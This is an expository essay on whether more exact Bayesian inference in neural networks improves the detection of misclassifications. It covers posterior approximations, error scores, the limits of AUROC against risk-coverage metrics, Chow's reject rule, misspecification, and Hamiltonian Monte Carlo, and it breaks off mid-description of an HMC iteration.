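# Whether more exact Bayesian inference in neural networks improves failure detection

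## Posteriors, ensembles and the detection of errors

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. Its prediction is an average over many weight settings, each counted in proportion to its probability given the training data. People want these networks mostly for their uncertainty estimates. If plausible weight settings disagree about an input, or if the average spreads its probability over several classes, the prediction is more likely to be wrong and a person can review it. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a network of realistic size, so every practical method approximates it. Some approximations need almost no extra computation, while others need an enormous amount. Whether closer approximations detect wrong predictions better is an empirical question, and the answer depends partly on how one measures detection.

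Failure detection means separating a classifier's wrong predictions from its right ones. It uses a score for each prediction, called the error signal, which should be higher when the prediction is wrong. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) describes typical uses, such as a diagnostic model that passes an unclear tumour to a radiologist and a lender's model that passes a borderline application to an analyst. Handing cases over is useful only if they contain a large share of the model's mistakes.

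### From one network to a posterior

A classifier with weights $w$ turns an input $x$ into one number per class, the logits $z_c(x,w)$, and the softmax function turns those into probabilities:

$$p(y=c\mid x,w)=\frac{\exp z_c(x,w)}{\sum_j \exp z_j(x,w)}.$$

The predicted label is the class with the highest probability. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) describes ordinary training as moving the weights $w$ in small gradient steps that reduce the average loss on the training examples. Training ends with a single setting of $w$.

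The Bayesian treatment starts from a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over weights chosen before seeing data. Chang (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Networks*, gives the standard choice, a Gaussian centred on zero with the same variance for every weight, $p(w)=\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$. The likelihood is the probability that a given $w$ assigns to the training labels, $p(D\mid w)=\prod_i p(y_i\mid x_i,w)$. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights given the training data:

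$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)},\qquad p(D)=\int p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\,dw.$$

The Bayesian model average is the prediction that results from averaging the network's output over the posterior:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw.$$

"Exact" inference means computing this integral correctly for the chosen prior and likelihood, which doesn't guarantee that the prior is a good one. Chang notes that individual weights have no intuitive interpretation and that the Gaussian prior is popular for its mathematical convenience.

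### What stands in for the posterior

Both integrals run over every weight in the network, often millions of them. The practical methods therefore put a simpler distribution $q(w)$ in the posterior's place and average over a handful of draws from it. Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, write nearly all of them in one form:

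$$p(y\mid x,D)\approx\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}p(y\mid x,w_k),\qquad w_k\sim q(w).$$

The methods differ only in $q$, which makes it possible to ask how far each $q$ is from the real posterior.

The MAP solution is the weight setting with the highest posterior density. It maximises $\log p(D\mid w)+\log p(w)$. With the Gaussian prior, the second term is $-\lVert w\rVert^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant, which is the weight-decay penalty, so ordinary regularised training approximates a MAP solution. Here $q$ puts all its mass on one weight setting. The network still gives class probabilities, which may be a good error signal, but one weight setting can't provide a measure of disagreement between the predictions of different settings.

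A deep ensemble repeats that training several times from different random starts and averages the predicted probabilities. Its $q$ is a set of $M$ spikes, each with weight $1/M$. The procedure does not ensure that the networks are a sample from the posterior, because each run ends wherever gradient descent takes it and each network counts equally regardless of how much posterior probability surrounds it. However, the networks tend to come from well-separated regions of weight space, unlike those found by a method that explores around one solution.

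Mean-field variational inference fits an independent Gaussian to each weight, $q(w)=\prod_i\mathcal N(\mu_i,\sigma_i^2)$, and so roughly doubles the number of parameters. Training maximises a quantity called the evidence lower bound,

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q)=\mathbb E_{q}[\log p(D\mid w)]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(w)\big)=\log p(D)-\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(w\mid D)\big),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The left-hand form needs no $p(D)$, so it is computable. The right-hand form shows that raising it brings $q$ closer to the posterior. But this divergence punishes $q$ heavily for putting mass where the posterior has little, and with every correlation between weights ruled out, the fit usually ends up too narrow and confined to one region. Chang notes a known symptom, overconfidence on inputs that lie between separated clusters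 of training data.

Monte Carlo dropout requires little change to ordinary dropout, which switches off a random subset of a network's units at each training step to limit overfitting. The Monte Carlo version keeps dropout on at prediction time, runs the same input through the network repeatedly (50 times in the benchmark discussed below) and averages the results. Each random mask sets some of the weights to zero, so the masks define a distribution $q$ over weights. With a fixed dropout rate, the share of units switched off does not depend on the number of training examples, whereas a real posterior narrows as data accumulate.

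The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian to the posterior around a trained network's MAP solution, $w_{\text{MAP}}$. A second-order expansion of the log posterior at that point gives $q(w)=\mathcal N(w_{\text{MAP}},H^{-1})$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior and measures how sharply the density falls away. For a large network, $H$ is too big to store or invert, so implementations simplify it, for instance by treating the layers as independent. The resulting Gaussian describes only one peak of the posterior.

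Stochastic-gradient MCMC tries to sample from the posterior itself. (MCMC is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that wander through weight space in such a way that the places visited eventually follow the desired distribution.) The simplest variant takes a training step and adds noise:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\,\hat g(w_t)+\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\xi_t,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the step size, $\hat g$ is the gradient of the log posterior estimated from a small batch of data, and $\xi_t$ is standard Gaussian noise. As $\epsilon$ shrinks towards zero and the chain runs on, the samples approach the posterior. In practice $\epsilon$ stays finite and the user omits the accept-or-reject step that would correct for it, so the method is cheap and biased. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a moving particle and normally keeps that correction, is the expensive alternative that draws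 from the exact posterior if it runs long enough.

### Scores for doubtful predictions

Write $\bar p_c$ for the averaged probability of class $c$. The plainest error score is $1-\max_c\bar p_c$, one minus the maximum predicted probability. A second common score is the predictive entropy,

$$H[\bar p]=-\sum_c\bar p_c\log\bar p_c,$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the classes share it evenly. With two classes these scores rank inputs identically. With three they can part ways. Probabilities of (0.50, 0.50, 0) have entropy 0.69, and probabilities of (0.55, 0.225, 0.225) have entropy 1.00, so the entropy score marks the latter as more doubtful even though its top class is more likely to be right.

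Mutual information measures disagreement between weight settings. It is the entropy of the average minus the average of the entropies:

$$I=H\Big[\frac1K\sum_k p(\cdot\mid x,w_k)\Big]-\frac1K\sum_k H\big[p(\cdot\mid x,w_k)\big].$$

The subtracted term represents ambiguity present under every weight setting, such as when a blurred digit could be a 1 or a 7. The remainder is a common measure of epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty about which weights are right.

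If two networks both predict (0.5, 0.5) for an input with two possible classes, total entropy is 0.69, expected entropy is 0.69 and mutual information is zero. If they predict (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) for another input, the average is again (0.5, 0.5), but expected entropy drops to 0.06 and mutual information rises to 0.64. The averaged prediction implies a one-half chance of error in both cases. A reviewer looking for mistakes would want to see both inputs, but selecting by mutual information would flag only the one on which the networks disagree. This is consistent with results for image classifiers in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019), where knowledge uncertainty (its name for the epistemic part) was much worse at detecting misclassifications than the other measures. A method can therefore represent disagreement among weights more faithfully without improving the score that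 best detects errors.

### Misclassification, unfamiliar inputs and calibration

Papers in this literature use "good uncertainty" to refer to three different tasks, and a method can do well at one and badly at another.

Misclassification detection is the task of predicting whether a given classifier is wrong on a given input, when inputs come from the same distribution as the training data.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs unlike the training data, often because they belong to none of the known classes. Whether an input counts as OOD does not depend on whether the classifier gets it right. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) therefore object to using OOD detection as a proxy for failure detection. The usual protocol rewards a confidence score for treating a familiar image as safe even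 when the classifier got it wrong, and it leaves unclear how to treat a slightly altered image that the classifier still gets right. Their benchmark gives the objection some support. Methods designed for OOD detection performed best when the test images came from an entirely different dataset. But the classifier's maximum predicted probability widely outperformed them under covariate shift, a change in the inputs, such as image corruption, that leaves the relation between input and label unchanged.

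The unfamiliarity signal can also be reversed. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) used mutual information to distinguish the subject area a language-model ensemble was fine-tuned on from other areas. For an ensemble fine-tuned on science and mathematics exam questions, new questions from that area scored as less familiar than questions from other datasets.

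Calibration is about the numbers themselves. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, among all predictions made with confidence $t$, a fraction $t$ are correct, for every $t$. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ predictions into $B$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\big|.$$

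Wide confidence bins can hide large calibration errors. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a 100-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In the bin from 0.9 to 1.0, accuracy and confidence differed by about two percentage points, but only half the predictions with confidence between 0.90 and 0.91 were right.

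A well-calibrated classifier can still be bad at detecting its own errors. If a classifier is right 80% of the time and gives every input a confidence of 0.8, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't separate its errors from its correct answers. Papers on Bayesian networks often report the log-likelihood of the test labels, which combines calibration, ranking and accuracy. Ashukha and colleagues found that, with each method at its best output temperature (a single rescaling of the logits), the correlation between log-likelihood and accuracy was above 0.95, and the gap between several Bayesian methods and conventional networks became much smaller in most of their comparisons. A gain in log-likelihood is therefore weak evidence of better error detection.

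### Why AUROC sees only the ranking

The standard measure of detection is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction receives a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. With scores $u$, $n_w$ wrong predictions and $n_r$ right ones,

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_w n_r}\sum_{i\,\text{wrong}}\;\sum_{j\,\text{right}}\Big(\mathbf 1[u_i>u_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[u_i=u_j]\Big).$$

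An AUROC of 1 means that every error scores above every correct case, and 0.5 means the score carries no information. AUROC depends only on comparisons between scores, so halving them, squaring them or taking their logarithms does not change it as long as their order stays the same, though calibration can change completely. Reversing the order changes AUROC to 1 minus its original value. In a small coin-toss example in *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019), it goes from 0.83 to 0.17.

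Jaeger and colleagues noticed that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds very high softmax probabilities to exactly 1, so the most confident predictions become tied and can no longer be ranked. For a vision transformer (a large pretrained image network) on CIFAR-10, switching from 64-bit to 32-bit arithmetic cut AUROC from 0.949 to 0.859. A drop that large could easily be mistaken for a difference between two inference methods.

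Temperature scaling, the most popular method for fixing calibration, divides all logits by one number $T$. It mostly preserves the ranking of inputs by confidence, but it can change that ranking when there are three or more classes. For example, two inputs with logits (2, 1, −10) and (2, 0, 0) have top probabilities of 0.73 and 0.79 at $T=1$, but 0.62 and 0.58 at $T=2$, which reverses their order. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) argues that this effect is real but small. On CIFAR-100, the hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, temperature scaling consistently improved ECE for three architectures but left the quality of the ranking largely unchanged, while ensembles of five networks improved the ranking most among the methods tried. Averaging over several networks can reorder inputs in ways that rescaling one network cannot. A better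 posterior approximation can help with failure detection only by reordering the inputs or by classifying more of them correctly.

### Comparing models that make different errors

That last possibility makes AUROC unsuitable for comparing models. Suppose model A classifies 100 cases and gets 20 wrong. Eighteen of the errors have scores above every correct case, and the other two are placed at random among the correct ones. The eighteen rank higher in every comparison with a correct case, and the two do so in half of theirs on average, so the expected AUROC is $(18\times1+2\times0.5)/20=0.95$. Model B classifies the eighteen correctly but still gets the other two wrong and ranks them at random. Its expected AUROC is 0.5, the same as for random scores.

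Yet B is the model to deploy. To see this one needs two further quantities. Fix a threshold and accept only predictions whose error score is at or below it. Coverage is the fraction accepted, and selective risk is the error rate among the accepted:

$$\mathrm{coverage}=\frac{n_{\text{accepted}}}{n},\qquad \mathrm{risk}=\frac{\text{errors among accepted}}{n_{\text{accepted}}}.$$

*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines the population risk as the expected loss, counting only accepted inputs, divided by the probability of acceptance. Plotting this risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve.

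A user who rejects model A's eighteen most doubtful cases keeps 82, of which two are wrong, a risk of 2.4%. Rejecting more does not lower the risk on average, because the two remaining errors are scattered at random among the 82. Model B's expected risk is 2% at every coverage, compared with 20% for model A at full coverage.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 98% |
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.50 |
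| Selective risk, all cases accepted | 20% | 2% |
| Selective risk, 90% accepted | 11.1% | 2% |
| Selective risk, 82% or fewer accepted | 2.4% | 2% |
| Area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) | 0.042 | 0.020 |
| Excess AURC | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Area under the generalised risk curve (AUGRC) | 0.028 | 0.010 |

The example is artificial, but Ding and colleagues constructed a similar one from a real network. They took their CIFAR-10 classifier and counted its 300 least confident correct predictions, out of 10,000 predictions in total, as errors. Accuracy fell from 95.3% to 92.3%, and the altered classifier was not better than the original on any input. AUROC still improved, from 0.937 to 0.981. The area under the risk–coverage curve, for which lower is better, worsened from 0.438 to 0.605 on the scale they use.

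Two methods can also rank differently by AUROC and AURC in ordinary comparisons. Jaeger and colleagues compared Monte Carlo dropout with ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to predict errors. ConfidNet had the better AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but dropout made the classifier more accurate and had the better AURC on both. Bayesian averaging is especially prone to this because it is most likely to change predictions on which the individual networks disagree, and these are often errors that were already easy to detect. A closer approximation to the posterior could therefore lower AUROC by correcting these errors, yet still be the better system.

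Ashukha and colleagues conclude that AUROC values for misclassification detection cannot be compared between models, because each model makes its own set of errors. In most cases they see no such problem for OOD detection, because the inputs and their labels stay fixed.

*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) defends AUROC against the strict version of this criticism, using a survey of 523 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy was 0.03, and the model with the highest AUROC was also the fourth most accurate. So AUROC does not systematically favour poor classifiers in practice. This is reassuring for large surveys, but it is weak evidence about any particular pair of methods, and studies of approximate and more exact posteriors usually compare only a few methods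 on a few datasets.

AURC has problems of its own. It averages selective risk over all coverages, so an error near the confident end of the ranking counts again and again in small accepted sets. Among 100 cases, an error at the most confident position adds about seven times as much to AURC as an error at the fiftieth. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose dividing by all cases instead of the accepted ones, which they call generalised risk, and the ratio then falls to about two. The area under that curve has a simple form, with $a$ for accuracy:

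$$\mathrm{AUGRC}=a(1-a)(1-\mathrm{AUROC})+\tfrac12(1-a)^2.$$

In a benchmark of 13 scores, switching the metric from AURC to AUGRC substantially changed their ranking on five of six datasets.

Excess AURC is meant to remove the effect of accuracy. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) explains that it subtracts the AURC a perfect ranking would achieve for the same classifier. Models A and B have practically the same excess AURC, so the result does not reflect the eighteen corrected errors.

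AUROC comparisons are cleaner when models have equal accuracy or the same predicted labels. Ding and colleagues prove that, of two models with equal accuracy, one has the better ROC curve throughout if and only if it has the better risk–coverage curve throughout. A study can also hold the predicted labels fixed, use each posterior approximation only for the error score, and compare AUROC on the same set of errors. Where accuracies differ and the labels can change, a study needs to report accuracy and a risk-based measure alongside AUROC. Some recent work at least pairs AUROC with a risk-based measure, as *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) does by reporting failure AUROC and AURC for each of its candidate scores.

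## Why an exact posterior should rank errors best

If the assumptions behind Bayesian inference hold, no method can beat the exact Bayesian model average at classifying inputs or at ranking them by their chance of error. These assumptions are specific enough to test one by one.

### From the posterior to the probability of error

Suppose the true labelling rule is itself a network of the assumed kind with weights $w^*$, and $w^*$ is a random draw from the prior. Each training label is a draw from $p(y\mid x_i,w^*)$, and so is the label of a new input $x$. Someone who has the training data $D$ but does not know $w^*$ can find the probability of each label by averaging over every value that $w^*$ might have:

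$$P(y=c\mid x,D)=\int p(c\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw=\bar p_c(x).$$

The posterior enters because it is, by definition, the distribution of $w^*$ given $D$. The averaged probability of a class is therefore the actual chance that the class is right, given the training data. Predicting the class with the highest average leaves an error probability of

$$r(x)=1-\max_c \bar p_c(x),$$

and any other label would have at least as high a chance of being wrong. So the plainest error score needs no correction here.

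*Bayesian Classification and Regression with High Dimensional Features* (Li, 2007) also proves that Bayesian predictions are well calibrated on average over parameters drawn from the prior and data generated from them. Calibration alone would not be enough for failure detection, as the classifier with a constant confidence of 0.8 showed. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) makes the general point that a perfectly calibrated classifier need not be optimal, although the optimal classifier is perfectly calibrated. The exact average goes beyond calibration because $r(x)$ is the chance of error for the particular input $x$, not just for a group of inputs with equal confidence.

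### Chow's reject rule

In 1970 Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to answer. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of $\varepsilon$. Accepting the prediction on $x$ then has an expected loss of $r(x)$, so the classifier should reject whenever $r(x)>\varepsilon$.

Hospitals and lenders more often know how many cases their staff can review than what a rejection costs. For them, take a list of $n$ test inputs of which the system must accept $k$. If $S$ is the accepted set, the expected selective risk is

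$$\mathbb E[\text{risk}\mid D]=\frac1k\sum_{i\in S} r(x_i),$$

and this is smallest when $S$ contains the $k$ inputs with the lowest $r$. The same ranking works for every $k$, so it gives the lowest expected risk at every point of the risk–coverage curve. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove the general version. Minimising total cost, maximising coverage at a target risk and minimising risk at a target coverage all lead to the same strategy, which is to predict the most favourable label and put a threshold on its conditional risk.

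Their result also covers a fixed classifier. If $h(x)$ is its label, the best error score is $1-\bar p_{h(x)}(x)$, the posterior probability that this label is wrong. One could therefore keep the labels of a deep ensemble and use the exact posterior only to score them. Keeping the labels fixed makes the AUROC comparison meaningful. Ranking by this score then maximises the expected number of wrong–right pairs in the correct order, which is the numerator of AUROC. The denominator is the total number of such pairs, $n_w n_r$, which varies with the number of errors the classifier makes, so the guarantee for AUROC itself is only approximate. When the labels can change, there is no such guarantee.

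### What the guarantee averages over

The expectation is over all the labelling rules that the posterior still allows and, before anyone has seen the data, over all the problems that the prior could generate. A user has only one problem, with one $w^*$, and another method may rank the errors on it better by luck. A single benchmark on which the exact posterior does worse would therefore not contradict the theory. If it did consistently worse across many datasets, that would be evidence that one of the theory's assumptions is false.

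The guarantee holds under covariate shift, where the test inputs follow a different distribution from the training inputs, provided that $p(y\mid x,w^*)$ still governs their labels and that whoever picked them had no knowledge of $w^*$ beyond the training data. Grünwald and Langford show in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* that the probability of the training inputs appears in both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' theorem and cancels, so the posterior depends only on how labels relate to inputs. Accuracy may fall when the photographs become blurred, but the averaged probabilities should fall with it, and the ranking should remain the best available.

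This argument fails when inputs belong to no known class, because every label is then wrong and $\bar p_c(x)$ is no longer the probability of being right. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) constructs such cases where Chow's rule, applied to the known classes, rejects every input the optimal rule would accept, and others where it accepts every input the optimal rule would reject.

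The guarantee rests on three premises:

1. The weight samples come from the posterior. They must appear in proportion to their posterior probability, and there must be enough of them for a stable average.
2. The prior and the likelihood fit the world. Real labelling rules must resemble draws from the prior, and real labels must vary in the way the likelihood assumes.
3. The error score is the posterior probability of error, and no other measure of uncertainty takes its place.

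Even if all three hold, the derivation does not show how much better the exact average is. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) derived the Bayes-optimal estimator for an artificial classification problem, as a baseline that no practical method can beat. The practical methods, both conventional and Bayesian, had very similar test error. Among them, a conventional classifier tuned for accuracy and then temperature-scaled had the best combination of test error and calibration. The study measured calibration and accuracy, so its results do not establish how well each method ranks errors.

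### Three weight settings and two inputs

A small example shows how easily an approximation can spoil the ranking. Suppose only three weight settings are possible, with posterior probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and there are two classes. On input A the settings assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 to the predicted class. On input B each assigns 0.7. The exact averages are

$$\bar p(A)=0.5\times0.9+0.3\times0.9+0.2\times0.2=0.76,\qquad \bar p(B)=0.70,$$

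so A is the safer prediction. An approximation that finds the same three settings but counts them equally gives A only 0.67 and leaves B at 0.70, which reverses the order.

| | Input A | Input B | Accepted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact average | 0.76 | 0.70 | A |
| Equal weights | 0.67 | 0.70 | B |
| Most probable setting alone | 0.90 | 0.70 | A |
| Mutual information, exact weights | 0.19 | 0 | B |

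If half of all inputs are like A and half like B, a user who accepts half of them has an expected selective risk of 24% with the exact average, 30% with equal weights, and 27% when rejecting at random. The equally weighted average therefore does worse than random rejection, although its probability for A is off by only nine percentage points.

The most probable setting alone, which stands in for the MAP solution here, is off by fourteen points on A but still ranks the two inputs correctly. So a closer approximation can rank errors worse than a cruder one. The theorem covers only the exact average, so it doesn't guarantee that each step towards that average improves the ranking. Under Chow's rule, even large errors in the probabilities don't change the decision as long as the probabilities stay on the right side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*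 (2020) points out that with a rejection cost of 0.2, it makes no difference whether the probability of a class exceeds 0.88 or 0.96, since 0.8 is already enough to accept it.

The last row of the table has the exact weights and the wrong score. Mutual information is higher for A because the third setting disagrees with the other two, whereas on B all three agree on a mediocre 0.7. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, derive the appropriate score from the loss that the user cares about. When every mistake counts equally, the total uncertainty is $1-\max_c\bar p_c$, and it splits into two parts:

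$$\underbrace{1-\max_c \bar p_c}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb E_w\big[1-\max_c p_c(w)\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_w\big[\max_c p_c(w)-p_{\hat c}(w)\big]}_{\text{disagreement}},$$

where $p_c(w)$ is the probability of class $c$ under weights $w$ and $\hat c$ is the class that the average favours. For A the total of 0.24 consists of 0.12 from ambiguity and 0.12 from disagreement. For B all 0.30 is ambiguity. Only the total gives the chance of error, and Hofman and colleagues conclude that a system for selective prediction should use the total and match it to the task's loss. In their experiments on OOD detection, by contrast, mutual information performed best. A benchmark that scores Bayesian networks by mutual information and then counts misclassifications has therefore abandoned the third premise, and a poor result there says little about the quality of the posterior.

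### When the model is wrong

The second premise is the hardest to defend. A statistical model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the distribution that generated the data. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) explains that, as data accumulate, the posterior of such a model centres on the parameter value whose predictions are closest to the real distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence. The posterior's spread no longer matches the real variability of the estimate, so a 95% credible interval may contain that value in more or fewer than 95% of repeated studies. In models with a fixed number of parameters, more data reduces the influence of a poor prior but generally not that of a poor likelihood.

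McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, explain why this damages predictions. The posterior is the distribution $Q$ over weights that minimises

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\int\log p(y_i\mid x_i,w)\,dQ(w)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p(w))}{n}.$$

The first term is the average loss of the individual weight settings. As $n$ grows, the second term vanishes, and the minimum usually lies at a single best setting. Good prediction requires a low loss for the averaged prediction, $-\frac1n\sum_i\log\int p(y_i\mid x_i,w)\,dQ(w)$, and a mixture of several flawed settings may achieve that when no single one does. If the model contains the truth, minimising either quantity leads to the same predictions. Otherwise, the exact Bayesian average can end up predicting like one wrong model, with hardly any uncertainty about its predictions. *Learning under Model Misspecification*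 (2019) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, that the posterior minimises an upper bound on prediction error which can be quite loose under misspecification.

The two inputs from the example show how this can affect a ranking. Suppose there are only two weight settings, equally likely beforehand. The first gives the predicted class a probability of 0.9 on A, the second gives it 0.2, and both give it 0.7 on B. The class is actually right 60% of the time on A and 70% of the time on B, so neither setting is correct about A. After 100 labelled examples like A, of which 60 belong to the class, the posterior odds are about 1,170 to 1 in favour of the first setting. The exact average therefore gives A a probability of 0.90 and wrongly ranks it as safer than B. A crude average that counts both settings equally gives 0.55 for A and 0.70 for B, which is the right order. A user who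 accepts the half of inputs ranked safest has a risk of 40% with the exact posterior and 30% with the crude average. More data would shift the exact posterior further towards the first setting, so the order would stay wrong.

The posterior can also settle on a particular setting by chance. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes how a Bayesian can become strongly convinced that one of two equally bad models is better. Suppose a model of a fair coin allows only a heads probability of 0.8 or 0.2. If 100 tosses produce 55 heads, the posterior odds in favour of 0.8 are $4^{10}$, more than a million to one. If they produce 45, the odds are the same in favour of 0.2. Both outcomes are ordinary for a fair coin. *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (2023) notes that posterior weights on misspecified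 models collapse too readily, and that the model they collapse on can change drastically with a fresh sample of data. Once one model has nearly all the weight, the average no longer reflects where plausible models differ, so failure detection can no longer use their disagreement.

Grünwald and Langford prove that exact Bayesian classification can fail even with unlimited data. Their model gives a classifier the same error rate on every input, but their data contain both easy and hard examples. One classifier has a low true error rate, and infinitely many others have a higher one. Some of these worse classifiers will make no training errors by chance, and if the prior gives them enough weight, their posterior probability exceeds that of the good classifier by an exponentially growing factor. In the worst case they prove, the best classifier is wrong on 20% of inputs and the Bayesian one on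 about 36%. With a uniform prior on the error rate, the MAP version estimates that rate as zero. Because the model has a single rate for all inputs, every prediction receives the same confidence, which gives an AUROC of 0.5 for error detection.

This family is artificial and has a particular kind of prior, and Grünwald and Langford stress that Bayesian inference is consistent under fairly broad conditions even when the model is wrong. According to *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010), the effect of misspecification on the quantities a scientist cares about can range from non-existent to profound. The proofs establish that an exact posterior can rank errors badly, but not how often this happens with real networks on real images.

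Statisticians have proposed handling misspecification by deliberately departing from the exact posterior. The most common method raises the likelihood to a power. Jewson reports that most of this work uses powers below 1, which spread the posterior out and protect against overconfidence. A cold posterior does the opposite and concentrates the distribution. McLatchie and colleagues instead minimise the loss of the averaged prediction, and their distribution stays spread over several weight settings when no single one fits. For a user who suspects misspecification, then, a method is not necessarily worse because it departs from the exact posterior.

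### Exact predictions from overparameterised networks

A neural network with more weights than training examples can fit almost any labelling of them, so there seems to be less reason to worry that the model excludes the truth. But the prior's influence need not fade as it does in small models, because many weight settings fit the training data equally well and their relative posterior probabilities depend only on the prior.

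Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, studied this situation with a model simple enough to solve exactly. Their networks predict a number, not a class. The final layer has a Gaussian prior, and the inner layers can take only $J$ fixed settings, $\Theta^{(1)},\dots,\Theta^{(J)}$. For each fixed setting the rest of the problem is Bayesian linear regression, which has a formula for its answer. The exact predictive distribution is then a weighted sum of Gaussians,

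$$p(y\mid x,D)=\sum_{j=1}^{J}P(\Theta^{(j)}\mid D)\;\mathcal N\big(y;\,m_j(x),\,s_j^2(x)\big),$$

where $m_j$ and $s_j^2$ are the regression's mean and variance, and each setting's weight depends on its prior probability and on how well it explains the training data.

In one set of experiments, Fisher and Marzouk drew 200,000 inner settings at random and varied the number of training examples $n$, the width of the final layer $p$ and the input dimension $d$. In several cases with ten input dimensions, up to 98% of the settings contributed noticeably to the prediction. With more dimensions and $n$ close to $p$, often only one did. They suspected that random draws were missing good settings, so they also constructed 1,000 to fit the training data equally well. These gave clearly different predictions for new inputs, even where $n$ equalled $p$. An approximation built around one solution, such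 as the Laplace approximation, would miss these alternatives and be overconfident relative to the exact answer. This supports the importance of the first premise, since what a method leaves out of the posterior can greatly affect its predictions.

The second finding is less favourable to exact inference. When $n$, $p$ and $d$ grew in proportion, the exact predictive distribution built from the constructed settings did not narrow, and its variance increased in the cases that Fisher and Marzouk summarise. They interpret this as evidence that the prior's influence on such networks cannot be fully removed, and they suggest that the full Bayesian prediction may be poorly calibrated. However, they used synthetic data and did not measure calibration. If the prior is right, a wide distribution is also appropriate, because it reflects how much uncertainty remains after seeing the data.

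Wider predictions don't by themselves harm error ranking, since doubling the predictive variance on every input would leave the order of the inputs unchanged. A prior would harm the ranking if it widened predictions more on some inputs than on others in a way unrelated to where the model makes mistakes. Fisher and Marzouk's experiments do not test this, and the theory cannot be used to test it because it takes the prior as given.

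## The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reference and whether it has converged

The guarantee for the exact average assumes that the weight samples come from the posterior. The best-known attempt to produce such samples for a realistic neural network is a very long run of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), described in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran it on 512 processors and released the samples for others to use as a reference posterior. How reliable that reference is depends on whether the chains ran long enough to converge.

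### How HMC draws a sample

Physicists introduced the method in 1987 under the name hybrid Monte Carlo, and Radford Neal's work of the 1990s, notably his 1996 book *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, brought it to neural networks. HMC treats the weights $w$ as the position of a particle and gives the particle a potential energy that is low where the posterior density is high:

$$U(w)=-\log p(D\mid w)-\log p(w).$$

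The particle also has a momentum $m$, with one number for each weight, and a kinetic energy of $\tfrac12\lVert m\rVert^2$. The total energy is

$$H(w,m)=U(w)+\tfrac12\lVert m\rVert^2.$$

HMC draws pairs of weights and momentum $(w,m)$ with density proportional to $e^{-H(w,m)}$. This density is the posterior over $w$ multiplied by a standard Gaussian over $m$, so discarding the momentum leaves a draw from the posterior. The intractable constant $p(D)$ drops out because the algorithm uses only gradients and differences of $H$.

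Each iteration has three stages:

1. Draw a new momentum at random from the standard Gaussian.
2. Let the particle move for $L$ small steps of size $\Delta$. A computer can't follow the motion exactly, so it uses the leapfrog method, which updates half the momentum, then the position, then the other half of the momentum:

$$m\leftarrow m-\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla U(w),\qquad w\leftarrow w+\Delta m,\qquad m\leftarrow m-\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla U(w).$$

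3. Compare the energy at the end, $(w',m')$, with the energy at the start, and accept the new position with probability

$$\min\{1,\;e^{H(w,m)-H(w',m')}\}.$$

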